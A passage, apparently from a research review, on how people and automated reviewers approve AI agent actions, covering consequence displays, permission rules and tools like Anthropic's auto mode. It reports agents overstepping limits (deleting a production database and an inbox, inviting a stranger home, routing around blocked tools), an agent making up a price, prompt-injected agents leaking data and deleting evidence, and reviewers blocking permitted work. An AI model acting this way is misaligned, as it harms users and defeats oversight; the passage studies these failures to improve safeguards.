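The new file inherits the full history of everything that went into it. The rule is deliberately cautious, because it applies even if the agent read an input without copying anything sensitive from it. But it keeps the raw invoice rows in the record even if the agent gives them a new file name.

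The screen shows the user's original restriction word for word, along with the exact file and recipient. Just above the buttons, the screen also shows that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass those rows to the auditor. The user can open the recorded steps behind this statement. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the user still has to compare the action with the restriction.

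Hossain and colleagues tested this screen, the consequence display, against three others with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. The conventional prompt briefly described the action. A second version added the exact details of the tool call, and a third also included the user's restriction and a full log in time order. The consequence display contained the same facts as the log but connected them. Twenty people used each version, and each person made 12 decisions, for 960 in all. Half of the requests were unsafe.

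| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Restriction and log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence display | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the missing information. It is less certain that organising the information around the consequence also helped. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the consequence display reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the display may not have reduced them at all. People decided about five seconds faster with the display than with the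 log. On violations that depended on a chain of several steps, there were 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 with each.

However, decisions with the consequence display took about twice as long as those with a conventional prompt, and people refused more of the harmless requests. The simple rule from the previous section gives an idea of when the display is worthwhile. At $30 an hour, the extra 17 seconds cost about 14 cents, and d rises from 45% to about 76%. If 1% of actions are unwanted, the display saves more than it costs once the possible loss exceeds about $46, before counting the harmless actions that people wrongly refuse. By this estimate, it would be worthwhile for Ana's plane tickets but not for a $15 museum booking.

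These catch rates would probably be lower in real use. When half of all requests are unsafe, people learn to look for problems, and Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk when violations are rare. The statements on the screen were also correct throughout the experiment. In a separate test without participants, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%), but only 51 of 80 cumulative violations when part of its record was missing. A summary that sounds confident but leaves out the crucial step could mislead people more than a plain prompt, and nobody has yet tested how users respond to such a summary.

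### Confidence and attention

A clearer display can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, people asked an agent questions such as how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made one up. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

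The second study compared ways of summarising the agent's work after it had finished, and a flowchart of its steps did worst. When the agent's answer was wrong, people who saw the flowchart judged it correctly only 39% of the time, compared with 65% for people who saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the gap is only suggestive, but the participants' explanations suggest a possible cause. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable, but a reasonable process can still include an error such as a wrong price.

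For the last study, the researchers built a new display around requirements and assumptions, each linked to its evidence. People who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, down from 271 with the original display. Overall accuracy was 77.1%, up from 72.9%, but with 12 people that difference is too small to mean much. However, people who wrongly accepted an answer were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.82 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.64 for the original.

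The design of the display may explain some of this, because it put a green tick next to each requirement the agent had recorded as met, even if the record was wrong. The consequence display takes its facts from a separate monitor, which should make this kind of error less likely.

Confidence was an equally poor guide in an experiment with programmers. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people code from an agent, some of it with a hidden defect. The code passed the automatic checks on the screen, though participants knew that these covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 tasks that had one. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5.

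Time was a better indicator. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. A visible failure seemed to make them more alert, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but by the same pattern, one bad booking might make Ana check the next one carefully, and a single good result could be enough to end the effect.

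In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when an attacker has taken control of their agent. They gave 303 people realistic tasks to do with a secretly compromised agent. In a travel task, a tampered tool made the agent inflate one company's prices so that the user would choose a rival. In an email task, a malicious message made the agent send out private information and delete the evidence. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted "unsure" as noticing.

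Most people noticed nothing, whichever type of warning they received. With a single warning at the start, 8.6% noticed something, compared with 20.0% with a reminder beside every response and 25.0% with alerts that interrupted the task. Only 2.7% correctly identified the attack. The comparison between warnings needs some caution, because Li and colleagues give the group sizes as 101, 103 and 99 in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another.

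Interruptions helped most when people could easily check the result. They raised the share who noticed the attack from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 7.9% to 15% in the travel task. Users could discover an inflated fare only by looking up prices themselves, which was the work they had given the agent. Warnings could also do harm, because people who missed the attack often took the alerts as a sign that the system was protecting them and trusted the agent more.

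### Which changes to approval have support

The fall from 17% to 5% and the widespread habit of turning approval requests off both support making fewer requests. An agent could prepare reversible work and ask about it once at the end. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them together. On 112 routine coding tasks, it needed fewer decisions from the user, and the agent succeeded as often as before. A personal agent could hold a set of draft emails for review in the same way. It couldn't hold back a payment that has already gone through, so some requests have to remain.

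Asking people to approve plans instead of single steps has weaker support. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people read plans and use them to correct the agent, but no experiment has measured whether they spot harmful ones. Plans also mainly help people catch misunderstandings that exist at the start. Ana could see from the plan that the agent had picked the wrong week, but not that a web page it had yet to open contained a prompt injection, or that it would later fail to find a price and make one up. Approving a plan therefore shouldn't count as approving every action that follows from it.

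Stating consequences has the best experimental support of the three, although the evidence comes from one small study and much of the benefit may come from showing people the relevant facts. When asking to send the file to the apartment owner, the agent would remind Ana that she had told it not to share the children's documents, and tell her that the attachment contains their passport numbers. Salerno and colleagues recommend that requests also make clear whether the user can reverse the action, and that users be able to reject an approach as well as a single action. If Ana could reject only the attachment, the agent might paste the same numbers into the message.

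Even with the consequence display, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, so the display shouldn't be the only protection against a loss that would seriously harm the user. It also takes half a minute to read. That is reasonable for the few actions in Ana's Lisbon trip that she can't undo, but if the agent showed her the display for every museum booking, she would soon stop reading it.

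## Permission rules set in advance

A standing rule lets Ana decide once about a kind of action, so she doesn't have to answer a request for every museum booking, but she decides before she knows the details. This seems to be why Muse invited a stranger to its user's home. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies*, Matt Robb, who was selling a keyboard in Toronto, had a standing setting that let Muse answer Facebook Marketplace messages. He expected it to ask again before anyone visited, but the setting allowed any reply, including an invitation to his home. Muse arranged a pickup at his building while he was out, and the buyer waited about 20 minutes before leaving with nothing.

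### From a wish to a working rule

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions and tried out five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. They describe each system in three steps: how the user specifies a rule, how the system derives an internal version of it, and how it enforces that version while the agent works.

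Suppose Ana wants her agent never to send the children's passports to anyone except the airline. She specifies this by typing a sentence or choosing from a menu. The system derives a condition that a program can check, such as "block any tool call that sends a file from the passport folder to an address outside the airline's domain". The harness enforces the rule by comparing every tool call with that condition before carrying it out. The proposals handle these steps in very different ways, and some use more than one approach:

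| Step | Approaches, with the number of proposals using each |
|---|---|
| Specify | No way for the user to state a rule (5), plain language (6), security labels (3), fixed choices such as "always" or "never" (5), structured rules or program code (3) |
| Derive | No translation step (1), a model predicts the rule from the request or context (7), a model translates the user's rule (4), fixed steps convert it (2), the system uses it exactly as entered (9) |
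| Enforce | The agent complies as best it can (1), the tool's maker supplies the check (1), a model judges each action (3), a model writes the checking code (4), ordinary code checks each action (12), the user decides each time (3) |

Writing rules in plain language takes the least effort, but the rules must then be translated into a form software can enforce. A menu needs little or no translation, but it offers only the choices its designer thought of. Michael and Roesner examined 21 systems for low effort, precisely defined rules and predictable enforcement, and none fully achieved all three.

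The commercial agents mostly relied on approval requests, and the settings didn't always work as their names suggested. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, let users set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", Claude still created an email draft without asking, and its log listed the action as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. A draft does little harm, but a user who chose that setting would reasonably expect to be asked first.

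ChatGPT's chat mode asked users before it used Gmail through a connected app, but its agent mode could also open Gmail in a remote browser, for which users couldn't set any permissions. A permission rule doesn't protect an account if the agent can reach it another way.

Users also need a way to withdraw a rule. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let them change or revoke permissions later. The commercial agents were generally better at this, but Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, kept a folder permission in old sessions and used it again if someone reopened them.

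### Errors in translation

A model can translate a plain-language rule into one that is precise but wrong. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a model to translate the written policies of customer-service agents into rules that ordinary code could enforce. One policy required the agent to authenticate the user before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that handled login, until the user had logged in. It also required confirmation for eight tools that only read information, so the agent would have needed permission to check a flight's status.

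Their system automatically checks the translated rules for faults like these. It repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for a retailer. A program can find such faults whatever the policy's author meant, because a rule that blocks its own precondition can never work. A rule that works but doesn't match what the author meant is harder to spot. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) cites a test in which researchers planted errors in correct policies, and five structural checks caught only 9.2% of the errors.

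*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) aims to reduce security-critical errors, including missing prohibitions and incomplete conditions. In Ana's case, a model could keep the exception for the airline but omit the condition about passports, which would allow the agent to send the airline anything. A model can also leave out whole rules. Wang and colleagues cite AgentSpec, a system whose automatic rule generation found about 71% of the necessary constraints.

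A second check can compare the translation with the original wording. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), rules that fail this check go back to the model for another attempt. Ana can't review policy code, but she could review examples of what it would allow. If the app told her that her rule would let the agent send the airline her bank statements, she would see the mistake at once.

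### Instructions and enforced rules

For many rules, the system only adds the user's sentence to the model's instructions and relies on the model to follow it, with no code to enforce the rule. Baracaldo (2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement in *From Alignment to Access Control*. Her main example is a coding agent that deleted a company's production database after clear instructions not to change anything. Access controls on the database could have stopped the deletion whatever commands the model issued. Yan cites a case closer to personal agents, in which an agent began deleting messages from a safety researcher's real inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting.

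Instructions affect an agent's behaviour, but not reliably. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), adding an organisation's rules to the prompt cut violations from 95.3% of risky cases to 40.7%, even though the models lacked some of the facts they needed to apply the rules. *SOCpilot* (2026) gave the same policy text to two models helping with computer security incidents. One model's violation rate fell from 54% to 47%, while the other's rose from 36% to 87%. Users therefore can't assume that writing down a rule makes an agent safer.

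Yu and colleagues tested the effect of enforcing a policy in code when the model had already read it. Enforcement cut policy violations from 66.3% to 2.6% of the airline agent's attempts to change something, such as a booking, and from 30.8% to 6.9% of the retail agent's. The airline agent's starting figure drops to 36.8% under a looser reading of a clause about confirmation, which makes the improvement smaller. With enforcement, the airline agent also completed more of its tasks when the researchers repeated them. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) likewise found that checks in code could improve both safety and task success.

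Enforced rules can block legitimate work too. In a banking test, Yu and colleagues' system allowed payments only to people the user had named or paid before. This stopped every payment to the attacker's account. But when a user asked the agent to pay a bill from a file, the system refused that genuine payment, because the account number appeared only in the file and the code could not distinguish a new supplier from an attacker.

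Other enforced rules are too narrow. A rule that blocks one delete command, for example, doesn't stop an agent from deleting the file another way. *ActPlane* (2026) tested coding agents against rules from real software projects. Three common methods, including matching tool calls against fixed patterns, detected only 34–40% of violations, while a system that monitored the agent's actions at the operating-system level detected 77.2%.

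The rules users write themselves tend to be the weaker kind. Wang and colleagues found that the agents they examined usually took users' policies as plain text, which the model had to interpret and follow. If Ana types "never send the passports" into a chat, she should treat it as a request to the model unless the app shows that it has been saved as a setting.

### What people do with their own rules

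Even perfectly enforced rules help only if people choose ones that decide whether an action is allowed. Yan tested this in the same experiment that produced the 59.6% catch rate in the previous section. In that experiment, 113 people in three groups supervised the same simulated day, and the 34 people who approved or denied every action were one of those groups. The user's goals required 11 of the day's 18 actions, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

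In a second group, a model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It let eight go ahead and sent ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The third group began by choosing allow, ask or never for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up travel times, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

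| | Approval of every action | Automated review | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who set their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment for the actions and their order, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who were asked to approve every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than people with automated review, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The 53.9% figure doesn't measure how well the model caught overreach, because the model sent every case to a person for the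 final decision.

The main cause was that people mostly chose "ask" rules. The 35 people in the third group set 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Each person faced seven cases of overreach, or 245 in total. The "never" rules blocked 31 of these and the "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 triggered approval requests, and participants approved 133 of them. Nearly 90% of the overreach that went ahead in this group therefore had a person's explicit approval.

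If these participants had refused requests as often as the people who were asked to approve every action, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than that group did. Yan's data can't show why they refused less often. People with never rules received fewer requests, so those who were asked may have been less cautious to begin with. But this can't explain the whole gap, because the approval rate is still about 58% even if the 31 actions blocked by never rules count as refusals. Setting rules might have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, though the experiment didn't test this.

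The potential benefit of a firm rule was clearest for private information. Both actions in this category were overreach, so a "never" rule would not have blocked anything the user needed in the simulation. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask" and 2 chose "allow". If all 35 had chosen "never", the group would have blocked about 54% of overreach instead of 39.6%. Participants could not have known this in advance, and in real life an agent sometimes has good reasons to read a private message. In other categories, "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the user's goals required.

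Participants in all three groups reported feeling similarly in control, and their ratings of effort, understanding and willingness to use the system didn't differ reliably either. A company that relied on these ratings would have had no reason to avoid the design that blocked the least overreach.

One weakness of the study is that not everyone was assigned to a group at random. The software randomly assigned the first 94 people, but Yan later added participants only to the third group, whose members set their own rules. Among the first 94, the gap with full approval was 25 points, so the later recruits didn't create the result. However, only 16 of those 94 had set their own rules.

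Nobody's money or messages were at stake, and the sessions averaged about 11 minutes. Over several weeks, the time saved by answering fewer requests could exceed the time spent setting rules. The designs also differed in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, whether or not the participant wanted it. For 31 participants, their rules led the agent to ask whether it could phone the airport to confirm a flight. All 31 said yes, and some may have wanted the call.

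### Sorting tools by their consequences

Yan decided in advance which category each action belonged to. A real agent connected to thousands of apps would need software to do this, so Yan built a classifier that uses a language model to label each tool's consequences from its name and description. On 100 tools that were new to it, the classifier matched human reviewers on the main type of action 90% of the time, but on the complete set of labels only 69%. The sample was chosen to include ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so accuracy might be higher on ordinary ones.

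When Yan simulated "never" rules using these labels, the system failed to stop 14% of tools in a blocked category and wrongly stopped 4% of other tools. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the share of blocked tools that got through to 11%, but raised the share of other tools that caused an interruption to 7%. The classifier was often confident when it was wrong, so asking the user about uncertain cases couldn't catch most of its mistakes. It was also inconsistent: when it classified 10 difficult tools repeatedly, the action labels changed for 5 of them.

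Even with these errors, a "never" rule seems more effective than an approval request. It would block about 86% of the tools it should, while the people who reviewed every action stopped 59.6% of the overreach. The comparison is rough because one figure counts tools and the other counts actions. The classifier also labels each tool by what it can do in general, regardless of the individual call, so a messaging tool gets the same label whether it sends a dinner invitation or a passport number.

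Developers can label their own tools instead, but many don't. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 25 open-source applications that connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard. They paired each application with a sample of tools that could do irreversible damage, and in 60.7% of the pairs nothing required a person's approval by default. If every application asked for approval to use any tool not labelled safe, that share would fall to 5.4%. But the applications would also ask in 82.6% of cases where a tool looked risky but was harmless, up from 32.5%. These needless requests would bring back approval fatigue.

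### Narrower permissions

A category such as "sending" covers both a dinner invitation and a passport number, which may be why so many of Yan's participants chose "ask." A scoped permission is narrower and might apply only to one recipient, one folder, purchases below a certain amount, or a single week.

Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built a system called Conleash that offers such limits when the agent asks for approval. If Ana's agent wants to email a photo from her Lisbon folder to the apartment owner, she can allow this one email, or all emails that send files from that folder to that person. Conleash describes each tool call by where the data comes from (s), where it goes (d), whether it is sensitive (t) and what the tool does with it (E), such as reading, writing or deleting. A new call can go ahead without a question if it falls within a permission on all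 four counts:

call ⊑ permission if and only if s ⊑ s′, d ⊑ d′, t ⊑ t′ and E ⊑ E′

Here ⊑ means "falls within", and the primed letters describe the permission. Sending another photo from the Lisbon folder to the same owner is allowed. Conleash asks again if the file comes from the passport folder, which fails the condition on s, or if the recipient is new, which fails the condition on d. If several permissions cover a call, the most specific one applies, and if equally specific ones conflict, the user decides. Prohibitions the user has written in plain language override every permission. Data also keeps its sensitivity when repackaged, so putting a private file into a compressed archive doesn't make it safe to send.

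Sixteen people tried Conleash and an ordinary interface in which "always allow" applied to a whole tool. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with Conleash and 13.3% with the ordinary interface, which fits the idea that people are more willing to commit to a narrower rule. Earlier permissions meant that 41.9% of tool calls needed no new question, and 15 of the 16 people preferred Conleash. An agent could also suggest narrow rules based on its user's past answers.

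The study is weaker evidence about safety. Participants came from university mailing lists and LinkedIn, and nine of the 16 used AI agents daily, so they were probably more experienced than most Muse users. Before the study, 13 of them said they used "always allow" just to stop the requests, and some may have done the same with Conleash. When the agent went beyond a permission, the system asked again, but Li and colleagues don't report how often participants then made the right choice, which Yan's results show is important.

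Participants also wrote 48 prohibitions in plain language, and Conleash correctly enforced 45. The other three were too vague. For example, "don't touch my photos" could forbid just editing them or even looking at them. Conleash also can't express a time limit such as "allow for today". Muse does have time limits, which would suit Ana's trip because access to her travel emails has no purpose once she is home.

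### A rule for a shopping agent

Such limits would clearly suit shopping agents, but Muse and Dots still ask about every purchase. Muse asks even if the user has connected the shop and saved a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment system for Dots that requires a security check for every purchase. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

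In Yan's simulated day, a spending limit can't separate the purchases the user wants from the ones they don't. The user wants a $35 ride to the airport, but not the $12 travel insurance or the $25 lounge pass that the agent also tries to buy. A rule that allows any purchase up to $40 allows all three. Because the ride costs the most, any limit low enough to block the insurance or the lounge pass would also block the ride.

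Ana could instead allow her agent to buy one ride from a named taxi company, for up to $40, before 10 a.m. on Saturday, and tell it to ask about everything else. Software can check the company, price, number of rides and date without relying on the model. The last two purchases in this table are added to test the rule:

| Proposed purchase | What happens | Does Ana want it? |
|---|---|---|
| $35 ride to the airport | Goes ahead | Yes |
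| $12 travel insurance | Agent asks | No |
| $25 lounge pass | Agent asks | No |
| $35 ride to the wrong airport | Goes ahead | No |
| $46 ride at a busy time | Agent asks | Yes |

Ana's rule is too broad because it allows the ride to the wrong airport, which comes from the right company at the right price. Under the simple rule for when to ask, an agent that is wrong 1% of the time shouldn't ask about a possible $40 loss. But Ana could also miss a flight that cost her $2,300, and the agent should ask about that risk even if she would notice only one mistake in twenty. The price limit doesn't cap what a wrong ride could cost her. She could add the destination to the rule, as long as the software that enforces it can check the booking as well as the payment.

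The rule is too narrow for the $46 ride. Ana may be asleep when the agent asks for approval, and then she would have no ride at 6 a.m. Raising the limit to $60 would fix this at little risk, because the rule allows only one ride. Without that restriction, the agent could buy ten rides that were each under the price limit. But Ana can raise her own limit whenever she likes, and a limit her grandmother could change as easily would do little to protect her if a swindler were telling her what to change.

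Under this rule, the agent must ask Ana before buying the insurance or the lounge pass. In Yan's experiment, people with their own rules approved each of these purchases 61% of the time when the agent asked. If Ana knows she doesn't want extras, she should choose "never" for them. She shouldn't choose "never" for all other purchases, because then the agent couldn't book another taxi if the first company had no cars.

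## Automated reviewers in place of the user

Even with the taxi rule, Ana's agent still interrupts her with many requests that no rule written in advance can settle. A language model could judge most of these requests based on what she asked the agent to do, at any hour and as often as necessary. Several companies now use automated reviewers like this, and Anthropic has published detailed figures on how often its own reviewer is wrong. Its auto mode began in March 2026 as an option in Claude Code, a programming tool, so most of the evidence comes from programming.

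### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's auto mode lets many tool calls through without a review. The agent can read and search files freely because these actions don't change anything. It can also take any action the user has allowed with a narrow rule. Auto mode ignores very broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check. Edits to files in the project folder also go ahead, since a programmer can inspect and reverse them later. The reviewer checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

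It works in two stages. First, a language model answers only yes or no on whether to block the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is no, the action runs. If it is yes, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and the second answer is final. Most actions pass the first stage and so skip the slower second check.

At both stages the model checks the action against a list of more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as permanently deleting data or sending private data outside, and a short list of exceptions. It then considers whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "can we fix this?" does not count as permission to fix it.

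The reviewer model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. An agent might write that an action is safe because the user implicitly approved it, and that could sway a reviewer that read this. Prompt injections enter through files and web pages, so leaving those out keeps the hidden instructions away from the reviewer. When Anthropic included all of this material, the reviewer did worse at catching overreach. It missed the least when it received only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

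Leaving material out can prevent the reviewer from checking where the agent got its information. For example, if Ana's agent cancels booking 4471 and Ana never mentioned that number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found it in her email or made it up.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and is told to continue the task in a safer way, without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. A mistaken block therefore usually means one retry, while an agent that keeps pursuing a forbidden result eventually needs the user's approval. Anthropic later added a category of actions, including sending secrets outside, that the reviewer should never approve even if the user asks. A user who wants one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

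### Auto-review and Sentinel

OpenAI released a similar system, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox, where it can read files and edit those in one folder but can't use the network. It has to request permission for anything else. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the sandbox and its limits stay the same, and the only change is that a second model, rather than the user, reviews these requests.

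*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After the denials, Codex found a safer way in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

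All of Muse's contact with the outside world passes through Meta's Sentinel, which Muse can't override. Sheasha (2026) writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Meta designed the system on the assumption that Muse may be under attack. Muse runs in a sealed-off part of its virtual computer. The security programs run outside that part, including models that check the main model's input and output for threats such as prompt injection.

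According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel checks whether existing policies authorise whatever is about to leave the virtual computer. Meta (2026) adds that Sentinel asks the user for permission when needed. Because Sentinel doesn't rely on Muse to ask, a prompt injection that takes control of Muse can't make Sentinel skip the request. But the user then has to decide, so these requests have all the weaknesses of other approval requests. Auto mode, by contrast, sends its first refusals back to the agent.

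Sentinel also depends on how broad the existing permissions are. When Muse arranged a pickup at its user's home, a standing setting already let it answer Marketplace messages. If Sentinel treats such a setting as authorisation, a message containing the home address would pass like any other reply. Meta's launch announcement includes no error rates for Sentinel to compare with auto mode's.

Some evidence supports keeping the check outside the agent's own model, as all three companies do. *SudoBench* (2026) tested software of the same type as OpenClaw, a personal agent that leaves every decision about authorisation to its model. When the models had no information about who had authorised what, they carried out most unauthorised requests. An idealised check in the harness, which always had the right answer, blocked every unauthorised request. But it couldn't correct the opposite fault. Even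 with full information, the models failed on 37–39% of the requests they should have carried out.

### How often the reviewers are wrong

Anthropic's first results, from March 2026, show what the second stage of auto mode gains and what it gives up:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Real overreach missed (52 cases) | Invented data theft missed (1,000 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
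| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have stopped about 850. The second stage cut that to about 40 but also overturned some correct blocks, so the reviewer missed more of the real overreach. The 52 cases of real overreach came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it. The reviewer missed about nine of them (17%), but with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

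In OpenAI's own test of invented cases, Auto-review denied 90.3% of overreach. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's testers could mislead Auto-review into approving some commands. Outside testers working for Anthropic found that auto mode stopped most but not all deliberate attacks.

Auto mode also did better than manual approval in Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions from real use, with serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of flagged sessions against 6.3%. A model graded each session for how severe the harm was and how clearly the user had requested it. "Serious" meant at least 7 out of 10, a level that includes deleting records from a company's live database. The gap held at every severity Anthropic tested. However, if the flagging system flagged more trivial incidents in auto mode, auto mode's percentage would be lower even if serious harm was just as common.

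In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers to Claude Code. A later release extended this to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In late October, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions in most Claude apps. This extends its use beyond programming, but the safety data Anthropic published covers only Claude Code.

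A little independent evidence covers other kinds of work. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on simulated tasks in banking and in Slack, a workplace messaging service. The reviewers in Claude Code and in Alibaba's Qwen Code blocked about 12% and 13% of the authorised actions, while the one in Codex blocked 0.7%. The banking and Slack tasks included no forbidden actions, so these results don't show how many the reviewers would miss.

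The 12% rate is thirty times the 0.4% on Anthropic's own traffic, although the tasks and the reviewing model were different. If planning Ana's trip takes 40 tool calls that need a review, a reviewer with a 0.4% rate would wrongly block something on about one trip in six. At 12%, it would do so about five times per trip, and Ana would probably try to turn it off.

### Clear danger, unclear consent

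In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorized the action. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the reviewer wrongly accepted this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the stored history of the code. The reviewer could also mistake approval of an earlier, similar action for approval of the current one. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

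If Ana writes, "Send the owner whatever she needs for check-in," the agent might prepare to send scans of the family's passports. Any competent reviewer would recognise that the scans are sensitive, but it might not know whether Ana meant to include them. Some hosts ask for identity documents, but she might have been thinking only of the arrival time. A strict reviewer would block the scans even if she meant to include them, and a lenient one would approve them even if she didn't. A more capable model wouldn't solve this if nothing Ana has written shows what she meant.

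The 128 programming and operations tasks in AmPermBench are requests with this kind of gap. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files linked to a range of tickets but doesn't say whose files. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope, compared with the 17% Anthropic had reported.

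Part of the difference comes from actions that never reached the reviewer. Edits to project files, which auto mode allows without a check, made up 36.8% of the actions that changed something. When the normal tool for a cleanup wasn't available, agents often achieved much the same effect by editing the files that recorded the system's state. Among the 160 actions the reviewer did check, it still missed 70.3% of the forbidden ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones.

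The rest of the difference comes from the choice of cases. Anthropic's 52 were actions in real work that had already drawn an objection, while AmPermBench deliberately leaves out the limits. Ji and colleagues therefore don't regard the two figures as contradictory. Neither figure is likely to be right for a personal agent, whose users give vague instructions all the time but seldom design them to trick it.

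Yang and colleagues repeated the AmPermBench tasks in November 2026 with newer versions of the three coding agents. The reviewers missed 54% of the forbidden actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They weren't reliably more likely to block a forbidden action than a permitted one. But for 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, neither the request nor anything the agent had read contained the rule that forbade the action. The researchers then added one sentence to each request, such as one that allowed the agent to delete only files that belonged to Alex and to one part of the project, and submitted the same actions to the reviewers again.

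| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions missed, original request | 67% | 92% | 80% |
| Forbidden actions missed, limits stated | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |
| Permitted actions blocked, original request | 42% | 10% | 29% |
| Permitted actions blocked, limits stated | 2% | 3% | 2% |

The scores for the original requests here differ from those in the first run because a reviewer can judge the same action differently each time. Claude Code's reviewer made 13, 10 and 16 mistakes on the same 24 forbidden actions on three occasions.

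Stating the limits helped far more than using a stronger model. In Codex, a stronger reviewer missed 82 of 84 forbidden actions, while the usual one missed 77. In Claude Code, the stronger model reduced misses from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because it refused to give a verdict and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

Letting reviewers see what the agent had read made no overall difference until the limits were clear. It then helped a great deal with commands that identify their target only by a number, such as cancelling booking 4471. In a common test across several models, reviewers who had the limits missed 60% of forbidden job cancellations without this material and 4% with it. Withholding the material protects the reviewer from prompt injection, so a designer has to trade off that protection against catching more forbidden commands.

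Clear limits also improved the agents' behaviour. In 384 new runs with the extra sentence, no agent attempted a forbidden action. Real users won't do as well, because Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the answer key, which made them complete and correct. Even then, a reviewer could recognise that permission was missing and still approve the action. Codex rated 30 of the forbidden actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, but approved 16 of them, nearly always on grounds such as the action being small or reversible.

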